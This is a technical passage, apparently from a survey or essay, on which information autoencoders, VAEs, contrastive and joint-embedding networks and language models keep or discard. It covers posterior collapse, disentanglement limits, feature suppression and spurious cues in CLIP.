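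Brightness, as well as size, affects what an autoencoder keeps. In the particle-physics images of *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics* (2021), the brightest pixels dominated the squared error early in training. After about 25 epochs, most of the remaining error came from dimmer pixels, but the network still reconstructed many of those poorly. In *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024), an autoencoder for small photographs mainly kept coarse, low-frequency content, even though its code had 1,600 units for 3,072 input values.

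### Short codes, long codes, noise and penalties

An undercomplete autoencoder has a code shorter than its input. With encoder f and decoder g, its loss is the reconstruction error ‖x − g(f(x))‖². A linear autoencoder of this kind keeps only the top principal components, as Yu and Príncipe (2018) explain in *Understanding Autoencoders with Information Theoretic Concepts*.

With nonlinear layers, the number of units in the code doesn't strictly limit how much it can store. For example, alternating the digits of 0.37 and 0.82 stores both in one number, 0.3872. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* notes that in theory a single unit could hold the whole input. Networks don't learn functions this intricate, so what a short code loses also depends on which functions training can find.

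An overcomplete autoencoder has the same loss but a code longer than the input, so it can copy the input. It is the only kind of autoencoder that can keep everything, but Shen and colleagues point out that a code that copies the input is useless as a set of features. Designers therefore add a constraint, such as the penalty in a sparse autoencoder that keeps most code units inactive for most inputs.

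A denoising autoencoder minimizes ‖x − g(f(x̃))‖² averaged over the corruption, where x̃ is the corrupted input. Its code loses whatever the noise hides, even if the code has plenty of room. If we add independent noise with standard deviation 1 to every pixel in the white square example, we can still identify the background's brightness more than 99.9% of the time because it affects so many pixels. Which side the square is on affects only eight pixels, so the best guess is right about 76% of the time.

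The contractive autoencoder, which Rifai and colleagues introduced in 2011, has a penalty on the code's sensitivity to small changes in the input:

‖x − g(f(x))‖² + λ‖∂f/∂x‖².

The penalty applies to every direction of change, and the reconstruction error offsets it only in directions where the inputs vary a lot. For one linear unit with the same weight a in the encoder and decoder, and a variable with variance v, the average loss is v(1 − a²)² + λa². The best a is zero unless v is greater than λ/2. With λ = 4, separate units for the earlier signal (variance 1) and nuisance (variance 9) would keep the nuisance and drop the signal.

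### Rate and distortion

A variational autoencoder (VAE) makes the code random. For each input x, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every unit of the code, and the code z is drawn from the corresponding normal distributions. A penalty keeps these distributions close to a fixed distribution called the prior, usually a standard normal.

Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, write the loss as D + βR. The distortion D is the average of −log d(x|z), where d(x|z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the original input. The rate R is the average of log[e(z|x)/m(z)], where e is the encoder's distribution and m is the prior. It is the average number of extra bits needed to specify the code for someone who knows only the prior. The two terms bound the information in the code:

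H(X) − D ≤ I(X; Z) ≤ R.

The standard VAE has β = 1, and other values give the β-VAE. The small set of red and blue circles and squares shows what β controls. Suppose the encoder and decoder are flexible enough to do as well as possible with each code, and count in bits:

| Code | Rate | Distortion | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Colour only | 1 | 1 | 1 + β |
| Shape only | 1 | 1 | 1 + β |
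| Full copy | 2 | 0 | 2β |

The full copy has the lowest loss when β is below 1, and the empty code has the lowest loss when β is above 1. At exactly 1, all four codes have the same loss. No value of β favours shape over colour. The information bottleneck does, because its loss includes the label. The rate limits how much information the code holds, and the rest of the design determines which information it holds.

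With a simpler decoder, what the code keeps depends on variance. If the decoder is linear and assumes normally distributed errors with variance σ², the best code holds ½ log₂(v/βσ²) bits about a direction with variance v, or nothing if v is below βσ². For the earlier signal and nuisance, with σ² = 0.5 and β = 1, the code holds 0.5 bits about the signal and 2.1 about the nuisance. Raising β to 4 removes the signal and leaves 1.1 bits about the nuisance, and at β = 18 or higher the code is empty.

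### Empty codes

Researchers call this posterior collapse. The encoder outputs the prior whatever the input, so the code carries no information. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, derive the same boundary for the standard VAE. Collapse occurs when the decoder's variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance along the first principal component. They report that experiments with several architectures agreed well with this criterion.

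A strong decoder can cause collapse in another way. If every image has 1,024 pixels that are either all dark or all light, a decoder that treats the pixels separately needs 1 bit per pixel when the code is empty, so a one-bit code saves 1,023 bits overall. An autoregressive decoder, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, needs 1 bit for the first pixel and none for the rest, so a one-bit code saves nothing overall.

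Alemi and colleagues showed this with data generated from a hidden yes-or-no variable plus noise. The data carried 0.5 nats of information about the variable (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A standard VAE with flexible components reproduced the data distribution almost perfectly, but its rate was only 0.0002 nats. They then trained the same model to minimise D + |0.5 − R|, which sets a target rate of 0.5 nats. The model reproduced the data equally well, reached a rate of 0.4999 nats, and its code separated the two values of the hidden variable. They got the same result from dozens of random starts.

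But the experimenters had to know the right rate in advance. *λ-VAE* (2026) lists several other remedies, such as changing the weight of the rate term or letting the encoder use more complex distributions, but still treats collapse as a problem that needs explaining.

These designs also differ in how measured information changes during training. In *Information Flows of Diverse Autoencoders*, Lee and Jo (2021) found that measured information about the input rose and then fell in some autoencoders trained on MNIST, especially those with a sparsity penalty. It did not fall in variational autoencoders or those with shared encoder and decoder weights, yet all the designs reached similar reconstruction errors on new images. The estimate depends on distances between activations, so the fall may reflect activations clustering together, as it did in classifiers.

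### Present but tangled

A code can keep a factor without isolating it. Pihlgren and colleagues also trained autoencoders on photographs of house numbers and tried to read the digit from a code of 128 units. With pixel loss, a small nonlinear network read the digit with 81.9% accuracy and a linear probe with 29.3%. With perceptual loss, the figures were 84.0% and 70.6%. The two codes held similar amounts of information that a nonlinear probe could read about the digit, but arranged it very differently.

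Training a network to reconstruct its input can also make the input's class easier to identify from the network's codes than from the pixels. *Training Stacked Denoising Autoencoders for Representation Learning* (2021) reports that linear classifiers always classified handwritten digits better from denoising autoencoders' codes than from the pixels. A nonlinear kernel classifier improved little, presumably because it could already extract the class from the pixels.

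The reconstruction loss doesn't determine how the code arranges information across its units, because a decoder can undo any invertible remapping of the code, just as it can undo the mixing of units in a linear autoencoder. A code with one unit for shape and one for colour therefore has the same loss as a code that mixes them.

This freedom remains in a VAE, even though its prior treats the units as independent. Work on disentanglement, which aims to give each factor its own part of the code, relied partly on the prior to restrict it. Suppose two independent factors z₁ and z₂ both follow the standard normal distribution. The mixtures (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and standard normal. A decoder that starts from the mixtures can generate the same images with the same frequencies, so no number of images is enough to tell which pair is the true one.

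In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved more generally that, for any prior with independent units, infinitely many remappings mix all the factors without changing the distribution of the codes. A particular method may still tend to produce one arrangement, but the images alone aren't enough to establish that it is the right one. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random start and the settings often affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did, and that there was no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels.

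Later work mostly added information that single, unlabelled images lack. In 2020, Khemakhem and colleagues proved that a model can recover the factors, up to simple transformations, if it also receives a variable that changes their distribution in enough ways, such as a class label or the time of recording. That year, Locatello and colleagues trained on pairs of images that differed in only some factors. The impossibility result concerns isolating factors and doesn't imply that the code lacks any information.

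### Autoencoders, classifiers and untrained encoders

*Fast Concept Mapping* (Clay, König and colleagues, 2021) compared three encoders of the same design, each with two convolutional layers and two dense layers, ending in a code of 256 units. All three processed images from a maze game. One was part of an autoencoder, one was part of a classifier of objects such as keys and doors, and one was part of an agent that explored the maze for a "curiosity" reward, given for reaching situations it could not predict.

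To read a concept from a code, the researchers took five example images and found pairs of units that were active together. The ten most frequent pairs defined the concept, and a new image counted as a match if it activated enough of them. They tested six concepts, each on 250 images that showed it and 250 that did not. The method worked better on the agent's code than on the autoencoder's for all six concepts, and the classifier's code was among the best. Using up to 50 example images improved the autoencoder's results only slightly.

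This doesn't show that the autoencoder lost the objects. The method detects a concept only if the same units respond to it each time, so a code that used different units each time would fail even if it held the information. The classifier had also trained on the concepts in the test. The random baseline consisted of random binary vectors, which contain no information about the image, so it can't replace an untrained encoder as a baseline.

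Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, did include an untrained encoder. They used 22 video games, whose memory records the true position of every object, the score and other variables. Linear probes predicted these variables from codes of 256 units, all produced by the same convolutional design. The F1 score combines two kinds of accuracy, missed cases and false alarms, on a scale from 0 to 1:

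| Encoder | All variables | Positions of small objects |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the most common value) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Untrained | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| VAE | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Supervised | 0.82 | 0.66 |

On average, these variables were slightly harder to read from the trained VAE than from an encoder with random weights. For small objects such as balls and missiles, Anand and colleagues give the same explanation as in the white square example, that the few pixels involved hardly affect the loss. In the game Freeway, the VAE scored 0.01, the same as guessing, and the untrained encoder scored 0.50. Either a collapsed code or a badly tangled one would produce this result. The supervised encoder was trained on the probed variables themselves, so its score is an upper limit for comparison and is not evidence about irrelevant variation.

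*Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* comes closer to measuring what a classifier discards. In its comparison of rebuilt images, mentioned in the first section, the error was 3.3 for the autoencoder, 5.4 for the untrained classifier and 6.1 for the fully trained one. The error peaked at 6.6 after four epochs of classifier training and then fell slightly. New classifiers trained on the rebuilt images reached 88.9% accuracy with the autoencoder's images, 85.0% with the untrained classifier's and 89.5% with the fully trained classifier's. The fully trained classifier's images were the least faithful of the three but at least as good for recognising the class.

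The results depend heavily on the layer. For a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, images reconstructed from the second-to-last layer had an error of 0.057, against 0.002 for the autoencoder's, but new classifiers did better on them (60.2% against 53.2%). At the last layer, new classifiers did worse on the ResNet's images (38.9%) than on the autoencoder's (50.8%). In pictures of clothes, both networks lost fine texture, but the autoencoder kept the grey tone of a handbag, while the classifier's reconstruction drifted towards a typical handbag shape.

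Two other comparisons are less direct. According to *Augmenting Supervised Neural Networks with Unsupervised Objectives for Large-scale Image Classification*, the intermediate layers of large classifiers preserve almost all the information in an image except some local spatial detail. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (2022) compared which pixels and training examples mattered most to the codes of MNIST networks. The pixels that mattered to an autoencoder and a classifier matched about as well as those that mattered to two different autoencoders, but the training examples matched much less.

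None of these experiments probes both an autoencoder and a classifier for a property that is irrelevant to the classifier's label. Hermann and Lampinen's test of colour in shape classifiers would do this if it also included an autoencoder.

### Adding labels or removing inputs

A supervised autoencoder trains one hidden layer to predict the label and also to reconstruct the input. Le, Patterson and White (2018), in *Supervised autoencoders*, found that adding reconstruction never harmed classification in their tests and sometimes improved accuracy on new data considerably, even though it preserves detail irrelevant to the label. For linear networks, they proved that the reconstruction term limits how much the result can depend on any single training example. *Augmenting Supervised Neural Networks with Unsupervised Objectives for Large-scale Image Classification* also reports better classification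 after adding reconstruction to large image networks.

These results seem to conflict with those of Dubois and colleagues, who found that networks with less readable detail within classes generalised better. Both findings can be true. A reconstruction term may stop a network from relying on accidental features of the training set, and the extra detail it preserves may do little harm if the label is still easy to read.

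Cheung and colleagues used labels to separate factors instead. Their code has one group of units, ŷ, that must predict the label and another, z, that is free. The loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + a × (label loss) + c × C,

where x̂ is the reconstruction, a and c are weights, and C is half the sum of the squared covariances between every unit in ŷ and every unit in z. For handwritten digits, two free units came to represent style, such as slant and size, and the network still classified 98.35% of the digits correctly. For faces labelled by expression, the free units encoded the person's identity. Changing the label units changed the expression and left the identity mostly intact.

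Without the penalty C, changing the label units had no effect on the faces, because the expression was also spread across hundreds of free units. With only a few free units, the network separated the expression from them even without the penalty. Zero covariance does not guarantee independence, though. For example, a free unit's value might be near zero for smiling faces and either strongly positive or strongly negative for others. Its covariance with the expression can then be zero, even though its magnitude reveals whether the face is smiling.

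Shen and colleagues removed irrelevant pixels before training an autoencoder. They trained a linear classifier and measured how much each pixel affected the boundary between every pair of classes. They dropped the pixels that had little effect on any boundary, and repeated the process until it stopped helping. They then trained a denoising autoencoder with 1,000 code units on the remaining pixels and used it as the starting point for a classifier. This reduced the test error from 11.85% to 9.92% for digits on a background of random noise, and from 14.82% to 13.58% for digits on photographs.

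The method suits centred digits, whose surroundings are in the same place in every image. It would not help if the object moved around, because then every pixel would matter in some images. A linear classifier can also miss pixels that matter only in combination, like the two coin flips in the first section.

### Is the reconstruction loss at fault?

Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko (2026), in *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?*, tested this in a simulated system whose true state they knew. A signal of four numbers rotates steadily over time, with a little randomness. Four other numbers, the distractor, drift independently of it. Each observation is 20 linear mixtures of signal, distractor and noise, and the experimenters can make the distractor stronger. The networks compress each observation into four units, and the experimenters then fit a linear probe to recover the signal from those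 units.

As the distractor grew stronger, the probe's score on the VAE's code fell to about zero. It stayed high for a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which has no reconstruction loss and learns to predict the representation of the next observation. Reconstruction alone might not explain this gap, because only the JEPA had been trained to predict the future. When the researchers also trained the VAE to predict the next observation, its score rose to between 10% and 20%. Four random mixtures of the inputs still scored higher than either VAE, so reconstruction had produced a worse code than random mixing.

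The VAE failed because it combined a reconstruction loss with a code too short for both signal and distractor, as in the one-unit example with s and n. Principal component analysis showed this. With a strong distractor, the first four components performed about as badly as the VAE, while components five to eight held the signal and scored better than the JEPA. The signal was no longer among the four directions with the most variance, but a code of eight units would have kept it.

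Potapov and colleagues then built an autoencoder with a longer code. It uses all its units for reconstruction, but a trainable gate selects four of them to predict the next time step. Its scores were stable at nearly all levels of the distractor and matched or exceeded those of the JEPA. The gate worked less well only when the distractor was absent, because a direction that never varies is perfectly predictable.

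The system is linear and small, so it doesn't show what happens with deep networks and photographs. The gate also works only if the signal is more predictable than the distractor. In a video, a wall clock is highly predictable, so such a gate could select it even if the task had nothing to do with the time.

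## Training without labels or full reconstruction

The JEPA in Potapov and colleagues' simulation recovered the signal without labels and without reproducing its input. Many widely used networks are trained this way. The information they keep depends on which parts of the data the designer trains them to match or predict, and some lose more than a classifier does.

### Two views of one image

In joint-embedding training, the designer makes two altered versions of each image, called views, by cropping the image, flipping it or shifting its colours. An encoder turns both views into vectors, and the loss falls as the two vectors become more similar. The encoder could minimise this loss alone by giving every image the same vector, a failure called collapse, so every method adds a safeguard.

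SimCLR, one of the best-known methods, compares each view with views of other images. Its loss, InfoNCE, is the average of

−log [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(z, zⱼ)/τ) ],

where z and z⁺ are the vectors for two views of the same image, the sum runs over z⁺ and the vectors for other images, sim measures similarity, and τ is a setting called the temperature. The loss is low when the matching view is easy to pick out from the other candidates. Researchers call methods of this type contrastive. Barlow Twins, a non-contrastive method, instead pushes the correlation between the two views' vectors towards 1 for the same unit and towards 0 for different units.

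Suppose the images are again red and blue circles and squares, the code is one bit, and the second view of each image has a randomly chosen colour. A code for shape always agrees across the two views, while a code for colour disagrees half the time, so the best code records shape. If the views instead keep the colour and change the shape at random, the best code for the same images records colour.

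Unlike training on labels, joint-embedding training penalises a network for encoding colour when the views differ in colour, because any dependence on colour makes matching vectors less similar. The penalty applies only to the vectors that enter the loss. SimCLR puts a small network, the projection head, between the encoder and the loss, so the layer before the head can still hold information that the head removes. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2020) notes that this layer is a much better representation than the head's output.

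### Content and style

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved when this kind of training separates what views share from what they change. They write each image as x = f(c, s). The content c is everything that two views of an image always share, and the style s is everything that may differ between them. If the views change colour, then colour is style, whatever anyone later wants to use the network for.

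The encoder g minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

where x̃ is the other view and H is a version of entropy for continuous variables, which is larger when the outputs are more spread out. InfoNCE approaches a loss of this form as the number of comparison images grows. The theorem states that at the minimum, g(x) is an invertible function of c. The code then determines the content completely and does not depend on the style in any other way.

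The proof starts from an encoder that depends on content alone. Its outputs for the two views are identical and can be spread evenly over the available range, so both terms reach their best possible values. Any other optimal encoder must reach the same values, so its outputs must also be identical across views and evenly spread. This means that it can't depend on anything that changes between views or map different contents to the same output.

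The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The function f is smooth and invertible, so the image determines both c and s.
- Content and style vary continuously, and essentially every combination of values can occur.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing, and can move to any value close to its current one.
- The code has exactly as many units as there are content variables.
- Training has unlimited data and finds the true minimum.

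In the paper's simulations, encoders learned a mixture of the content variables when the code had too few units, and encoded style in the spare units when it had too many, because this raises the entropy.

Style can also remain readable when the theorem holds, because the theorem allows style to depend on content. In simulations with five content and five style variables, a nonlinear probe recovered the content almost perfectly in every case. The probe explained 7% of the variance in style when the two were independent, and 80% when style depended on content.

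The researchers then rendered images of seven kinds of 3D object under coloured lights and trained a ResNet-18 with the SimCLR loss and an eight-unit code. The table shows how well probes read four properties, measured by accuracy for class and by share of variance explained for the others.

| How the views differ | Class | Object position | Background hue | Object rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
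| Colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Small crops and colours | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Background hue behaved as the theorem predicts, but object class did not. Neither cropping nor recolouring changes an object's class, so the encoder should have kept class information in all three cases. With small crops alone, however, the encoder kept almost nothing except the background hue, even though it had eight units, and classification accuracy was no better than guessing among seven classes.

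When von Kügelgen and colleagues changed the scene's settings directly and rendered it again, class accuracy was 1.00 every time. Editing the finished image can break the theorem's assumptions. An edit may change several properties together or introduce new ones, such as colour combinations that no rendered scene contains, and the encoder can match views on those instead of on class. Object position also remained fairly readable when crops and colour changes were combined, although cropping moves the object. The researchers therefore advise caution about using views to isolate particular properties, especially in medical imaging.

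### How closely the views must match the nuisance

A designer may not know which variation is irrelevant, or how to alter it. *Joint‑Embedding vs Reconstruction* analyzes this case for linear models. Each input consists of signal components, which matter to the task, and irrelevant noise components in separate directions. Each view adds generic random noise to the input, plus α times a fresh sample of the irrelevant noise, so α measures how well the views are aligned with what the network should ignore.

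The paper compares three objectives. Regression predicts labels from a view. Reconstruction restores the input from a view, as in a denoising autoencoder. Joint embedding makes the codes of two views match, while keeping the code's units uncorrelated and their variance at 1.

With enough labeled examples, the regression ignores the noise for any α, because inputs with the same label have different noise. The two label-free methods recover the signal alone only if α is above a threshold, even with unlimited examples. If α is large enough, all three methods ignore the noise even with few examples.

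The thresholds come from how each label-free method ranks directions. If a direction has variance v and the views add variance a to it, the ranking is by

reconstruction: v²/(v + a),

joint embedding: v/(v + a).

As in the earlier two-variable example, the code has one unit, the signal has variance 1 and the nuisance has variance 9. If the views add variance 1 to the signal, the signal scores 0.5 under both rules. The table shows how much variance the views must add to the nuisance before each method selects the signal, both for this nuisance and for a weaker one.

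| Variance of the nuisance | Joint embedding | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | more than 9 | more than 153 |
| 0.25 | more than 0.25 | none |

Reconstruction drops the weak nuisance even if the views don't alter it, because it contributes so little to the error. Joint embedding keeps it in that case, because an unaltered variable is the same in every view. In general, joint embedding needs less alignment than reconstruction when the irrelevant noise is strong, and more when it is weak. With a single signal component, the two methods need the same alignment when signal and nuisance have equal variance. Unlike PCA, joint embedding is also unaffected by a variable's units, because changing the units multiplies v and a by the same factor and leaves v/(v + a) unchanged.

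Linear models trained on MNIST digits with added noise behaved as predicted. For deep networks, the experiments measured linear-probe accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes under three kinds of image corruption. BYOL and DINO are joint-embedding methods, and MAE is the masked autoencoder. Each cell gives the accuracy at the mildest and most severe of five corruption levels.

| Method | Pixelation | Gaussian noise | Zoom blur | Average relative drop |
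|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 66.7% → 58.7% | 67.2% → 56.4% | 70.1% → 63.8% | 12.4% |
| DINO | 68.7% → 60.2% | 67.6% → 59.0% | 69.4% → 64.9% | 10.5% |
| MAE | 64.9% → 46.8% | 61.6% → 44.8% | 64.1% → 51.3% | 25.1% |

DINO and MAE both used vision transformers, so architecture is unlikely to explain the gap between them. But pixelation and blur also destroy details that identify the object, whereas the noise in the linear model leaves the signal intact, so the results agree with the theory but do not isolate the effect of irrelevant variation.

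Another experiment is closer to the theory's claim about alignment. On CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, a joint-embedding method called VICReg separated the classes poorly, while a supervised network still separated them. Adding light fog to VICReg's views improved the separation, but someone had to know that fog was the problem. von Kügelgen and colleagues remark that choosing views with such knowledge is arguably a weak form of supervision.

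### Easy features crowd out others

Two views usually share many properties, and a contrastive network may learn only some of them. For example, views made by random cropping alone share both the object's class and the image's overall colours, which Chen and colleagues describe as competing features. Unless the views also change the colours, the network learns colour at the expense of class, and the representation is much worse.

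To control the competition between features, they added an easy feature to images. In one set, extra channels alongside the red, green and blue ones encode a random integer shared by both views. A few bits of such a feature could weaken or prevent the learning of everything else.

The matching task explains some of this. Finding the right view among 512 candidates takes at most 9 bits. If every image carries a random 20-bit number, the chance that any other candidate has the same one is about 0.05%, so the network can almost always find the right view from the number alone. A 2-bit number still leaves about 128 candidates, so the photograph should remain useful. The fact that only a few bits still cause suppression therefore suggests that the order in which training finds features also matters.

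Multiple objects in an image do not by themselves cause suppression. After SimCLR was trained on canvases with 16 handwritten digits of equal size, a linear classifier on its representation recognised single digits with 96–98% accuracy. But when there were two digits and one was much larger, the large digit suppressed the small one.

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that minimising InfoNCE does not determine which features an encoder keeps. With unlimited comparison images, the loss is lowest when matching views get the same vector and the vectors spread evenly over a sphere. If each feature is also spread evenly over a sphere of the same dimension, an encoder can reach this minimum by copying any one feature and ignoring the rest. So for every feature, one optimal encoder keeps it and another suppresses it, much like Sevetlidis's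 two classifiers with identical predictions but different representations.

They also trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings on Trifeature, the dataset of coloured and textured shapes that Hermann and Lampinen used. In encoders with a lower loss, probes tended to read colour better but shape and texture worse. At high SimCLR temperatures, probes read colour well and the other two properties badly, and at low temperatures the pattern reversed.

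A low temperature gives more weight to the non-matching images that the encoder represents as most similar. If the encoder relies on colour, those are images of the same colour, and it needs shape or texture to tell them apart. But a second proof shows that if all the images in a comparison share a feature, the best encoder suppresses that feature. Harder comparisons therefore add new features to the representation but weaken the old ones. Colour remained partly readable in Hermann and Lampinen's shape classifiers, while a label-free network trained on the same kind of images can represent either shape or colour badly, depending on one setting.

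Robinson and colleagues try to reduce suppression by shifting the vectors during training in the direction that makes the matching view hardest to identify. This weakens whatever features the encoder currently relies on. The encoder then trains on both the original and the shifted vectors. The method reduced suppression and improved results on ordinary photographs and medical images.

A longer code may also help. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) proves that easy, irrelevant features can suppress the class when the code has too few units, and reports less suppression with longer codes on digits with added random bits. But even with a long code, training can get stuck in solutions that discard much of the input, according to *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020). That paper adds a second task that forces the network to retain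 information about the input, which brings back some of the pressure of reconstruction. Robinson and colleagues cite work in which adding an autoencoder protected some features but harmed others.

### Text, logos and people

Suppression can leave widely used networks dependent on the wrong parts of an image. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) looks for such cases in several pretrained models. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its owner. They used BiLRP, a method that divides the similarity score between two images' representations among pairs of image regions, to show which pairs make the network treat the images as alike.

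One of the models was PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder so that images match their captions. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. All its mistakes were on one of the two image collections in the test, where its accuracy was 75.2% and it wrongly flagged 40% of the negative scans. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP represented COVID-positive scans as similar because of text printed on them.

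The original CLIP had a related weakness. It represented two garbage trucks as similar partly because both photographs had a text logo in the corner. A linear classifier on CLIP distinguished eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when the researchers put the logo on every image. The accuracy of a supervised network of the same design fell from 83.8% to 83.2%. When the researchers removed the CLIP channels that responded most to text, CLIP's accuracy on the images with logos rose to 85.0%.

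For photographs of fish, the similarity scores of all the label-free models depended on the people in the picture. The researchers then tested images that all contained people, with the classes rebalanced:

| Model | All fish images | Images with people |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised | 86.2% | 84.2% |

Kauffmann and colleagues trace these habits to the training tasks. Text and faces often help to match a photograph with its caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are trained to match two crops of the same picture, and a person in the centre tends to appear in both, which is enough to match them.

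CLIP lost only slightly more accuracy than the supervised network on the fish, and SimCLR and Barlow Twins were almost unaffected by the truck logo, so the comparison does not show that labels always protect a network. Captions, like labels, describe what is in an image, so CLIP has more guidance than SimCLR or Barlow Twins. Linear classifiers could distinguish 16 kinds of fish with more than 80% accuracy from every model's representation, even though the paper describes fish features as suppressed. BiLRP explains a similarity score, which depends mostly on the largest differences in a representation, whereas a linear classifier can amplify small differences.

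### Predicting a representation

Joint-embedding predictive architectures replace agreement with prediction. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, describe the version for images, I-JEPA. One encoder represents the visible part of an image, x, and another represents a hidden part, y. A predictor g tries to produce the hidden part's representation, with the loss

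E‖g(f₁(x), z) − f₂(y)‖²,

where f₁ and f₂ are the encoders and z tells the predictor which part is missing. To prevent collapse, the gradient does not flow into f₂, whose weights are a slowly updated copy of those of f₁.

The visible part of an image often fits several versions of the hidden part. If it shows a pavement and a parked car, the hidden part might contain a fire hydrant or a pedestrian. A masked autoencoder is penalized for every hidden pixel it cannot predict, but a JEPA learns the representation it has to predict, so it can lower the loss by leaving unpredictable details out of that representation.

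This raises the concern that a JEPA trained on video would ignore anything unpredictable, even if it mattered. A traffic light that changes at random is an example. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argue that such a feature can survive if it helps to predict others. Let S be a set of features and Y_t(S) their values at time t. The safeguard against collapse fixes how much entropy the code has. Among the sets that fit, they prove that an ideally trained encoder keeps one with the largest possible

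I(Y_t(S); Y_{t+1}(S)),

which is how much the set's current values reveal about its next values.

For example, suppose a light is red or green at random at every step, and a cyclist rides or stops at the next step according to the light's current colour. Neither the light's colour nor the cyclist's move helps predict its own next value, but together they carry 1 bit about their joint future, because the light determines what the cyclist does next. A code with room for two bits might instead store two independent background features, each of which stays the same with probability 0.85. Each carries 0.39 bits about its own future, or 0.78 for both, which is less than the light and the cyclist carry. If the probability rises to 0.9, the background pair carries 1.06 bits and replaces the light and the cyclist in the code, even though their behaviour hasn't changed.

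The experiments used sequences of picture collages and a code of three units. A light took one of two values at random, and with probability q it determined which of two pictures would change next. As q increased, probes read the light more accurately, even though its next value remained unpredictable. In another experiment, two pairs of pictures shared the code, and making one pair more predictable made the other harder to read.

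Rewarding the network for reconstructing a single picture also made that picture's partner easier to read. When the predictor received one picture as an extra input, the two members of the competing pair changed in opposite directions. The theory does not explain this result, because it assigns a value only to the pair as a whole. The experiments test the direction of each effect in very small systems, so the size of these effects in large video models is unknown.

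The same principle explains why a JEPA may keep irrelevant variation. A background that stays fixed during a video is perfectly predictable. In a 2022 study by Sobal and colleagues (cited by Levy and colleagues), a JEPA represented a moving object better when the background changed randomly at every step than when it stayed fixed. In a 2026 experiment by the Enigma Team, a small fixed pattern took up most of the code. A JEPA can also lose relevant features. Karmann and colleagues (2026) found that a JEPA trained on the video game Pong encoded the slowly changing score and suppressed the ball. Pendharkar (2026) found that a random visual cue was barely readable even though it determined which action earned a reward. The training loss did not include the reward, so nothing in training distinguished the cue from irrelevant noise.

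### Predicting the next token

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Each target is a single token, but predicting well over a whole text can require information that isn't needed to predict the very next token.

Suppose a source prints binary digits in groups of three. The first two are random, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The second digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, so remembering the first does not help to predict it. But the third depends on both, so a state that is sufficient for predicting the entire future has to store the first digit.

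The belief state is the set of probabilities, given the text so far, that the source is in each of its possible hidden conditions. A hidden condition can include, for example, the source's position within a group and the digits it has to remember. The belief state determines the next-token probabilities, but two different belief states can give the same next-token probabilities.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tested whether transformers trained on sequences from known sources learn belief states. For a source with three hidden conditions, every belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points form a fractal pattern. The residual stream is the vector that each layer reads and adds to, and a linear projection of its final value closely reproduced this pattern.

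That source also has three tokens, and its next-token probabilities determine the belief state, so the last layer might contain the pattern only because it needs those probabilities. The three-digit source is a better test because its belief states and next-token probabilities differ. The paper found that this source's belief states were spread over the residual streams of several layers. This fits the loss, which directly requires only the next-token probabilities from the last layer.

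Such information goes beyond the target at one position, but it can still lower the training loss, which adds up the errors at all positions. Later positions can read the activations computed at earlier ones, so storing the first digit helps the network two positions later. Belief states explain why a network would keep information about the future, but not why it would keep details of the text that have no bearing on what comes next.

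### What injectivity leaves open

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that transformers give different texts different activations. Their proof holds for random weights as well as trained ones, so it cannot show which details training kept from a text. It also sets no minimum distance between two texts' activations, so a small amount of noise could make them indistinguishable.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) distinguishes two senses of "invertible". Transformers are not invertible as functions of arbitrary vectors, because several of their operations can map different inputs to the same output. A search for an input vector that produces a given output may therefore find one that does not resemble the original. Language models are invertible on actual texts, which are a much smaller set of inputs. The paper counts a model as invertible if one can find the inverse function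 in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm recovers the text by running the model itself, which takes far more computation than a linear probe.

The proof also treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 15.6 bits. A vector of 4,096 activations stored with 16 bits each holds at most 65,536 bits. For sequences of more than about 4,200 tokens, there are more possible inputs than possible vectors, so some inputs must share a vector. Most of these sequences are gibberish, so tests on real text may never find such a pair.

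A given probe may be unable to read a property even from exact activations. For example, if a layer stores the two random digits of the three-digit source in separate units, a linear probe cannot predict the third digit, just as it could not read shape from the earlier code for colour and match.

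## Information that is present and information that is used

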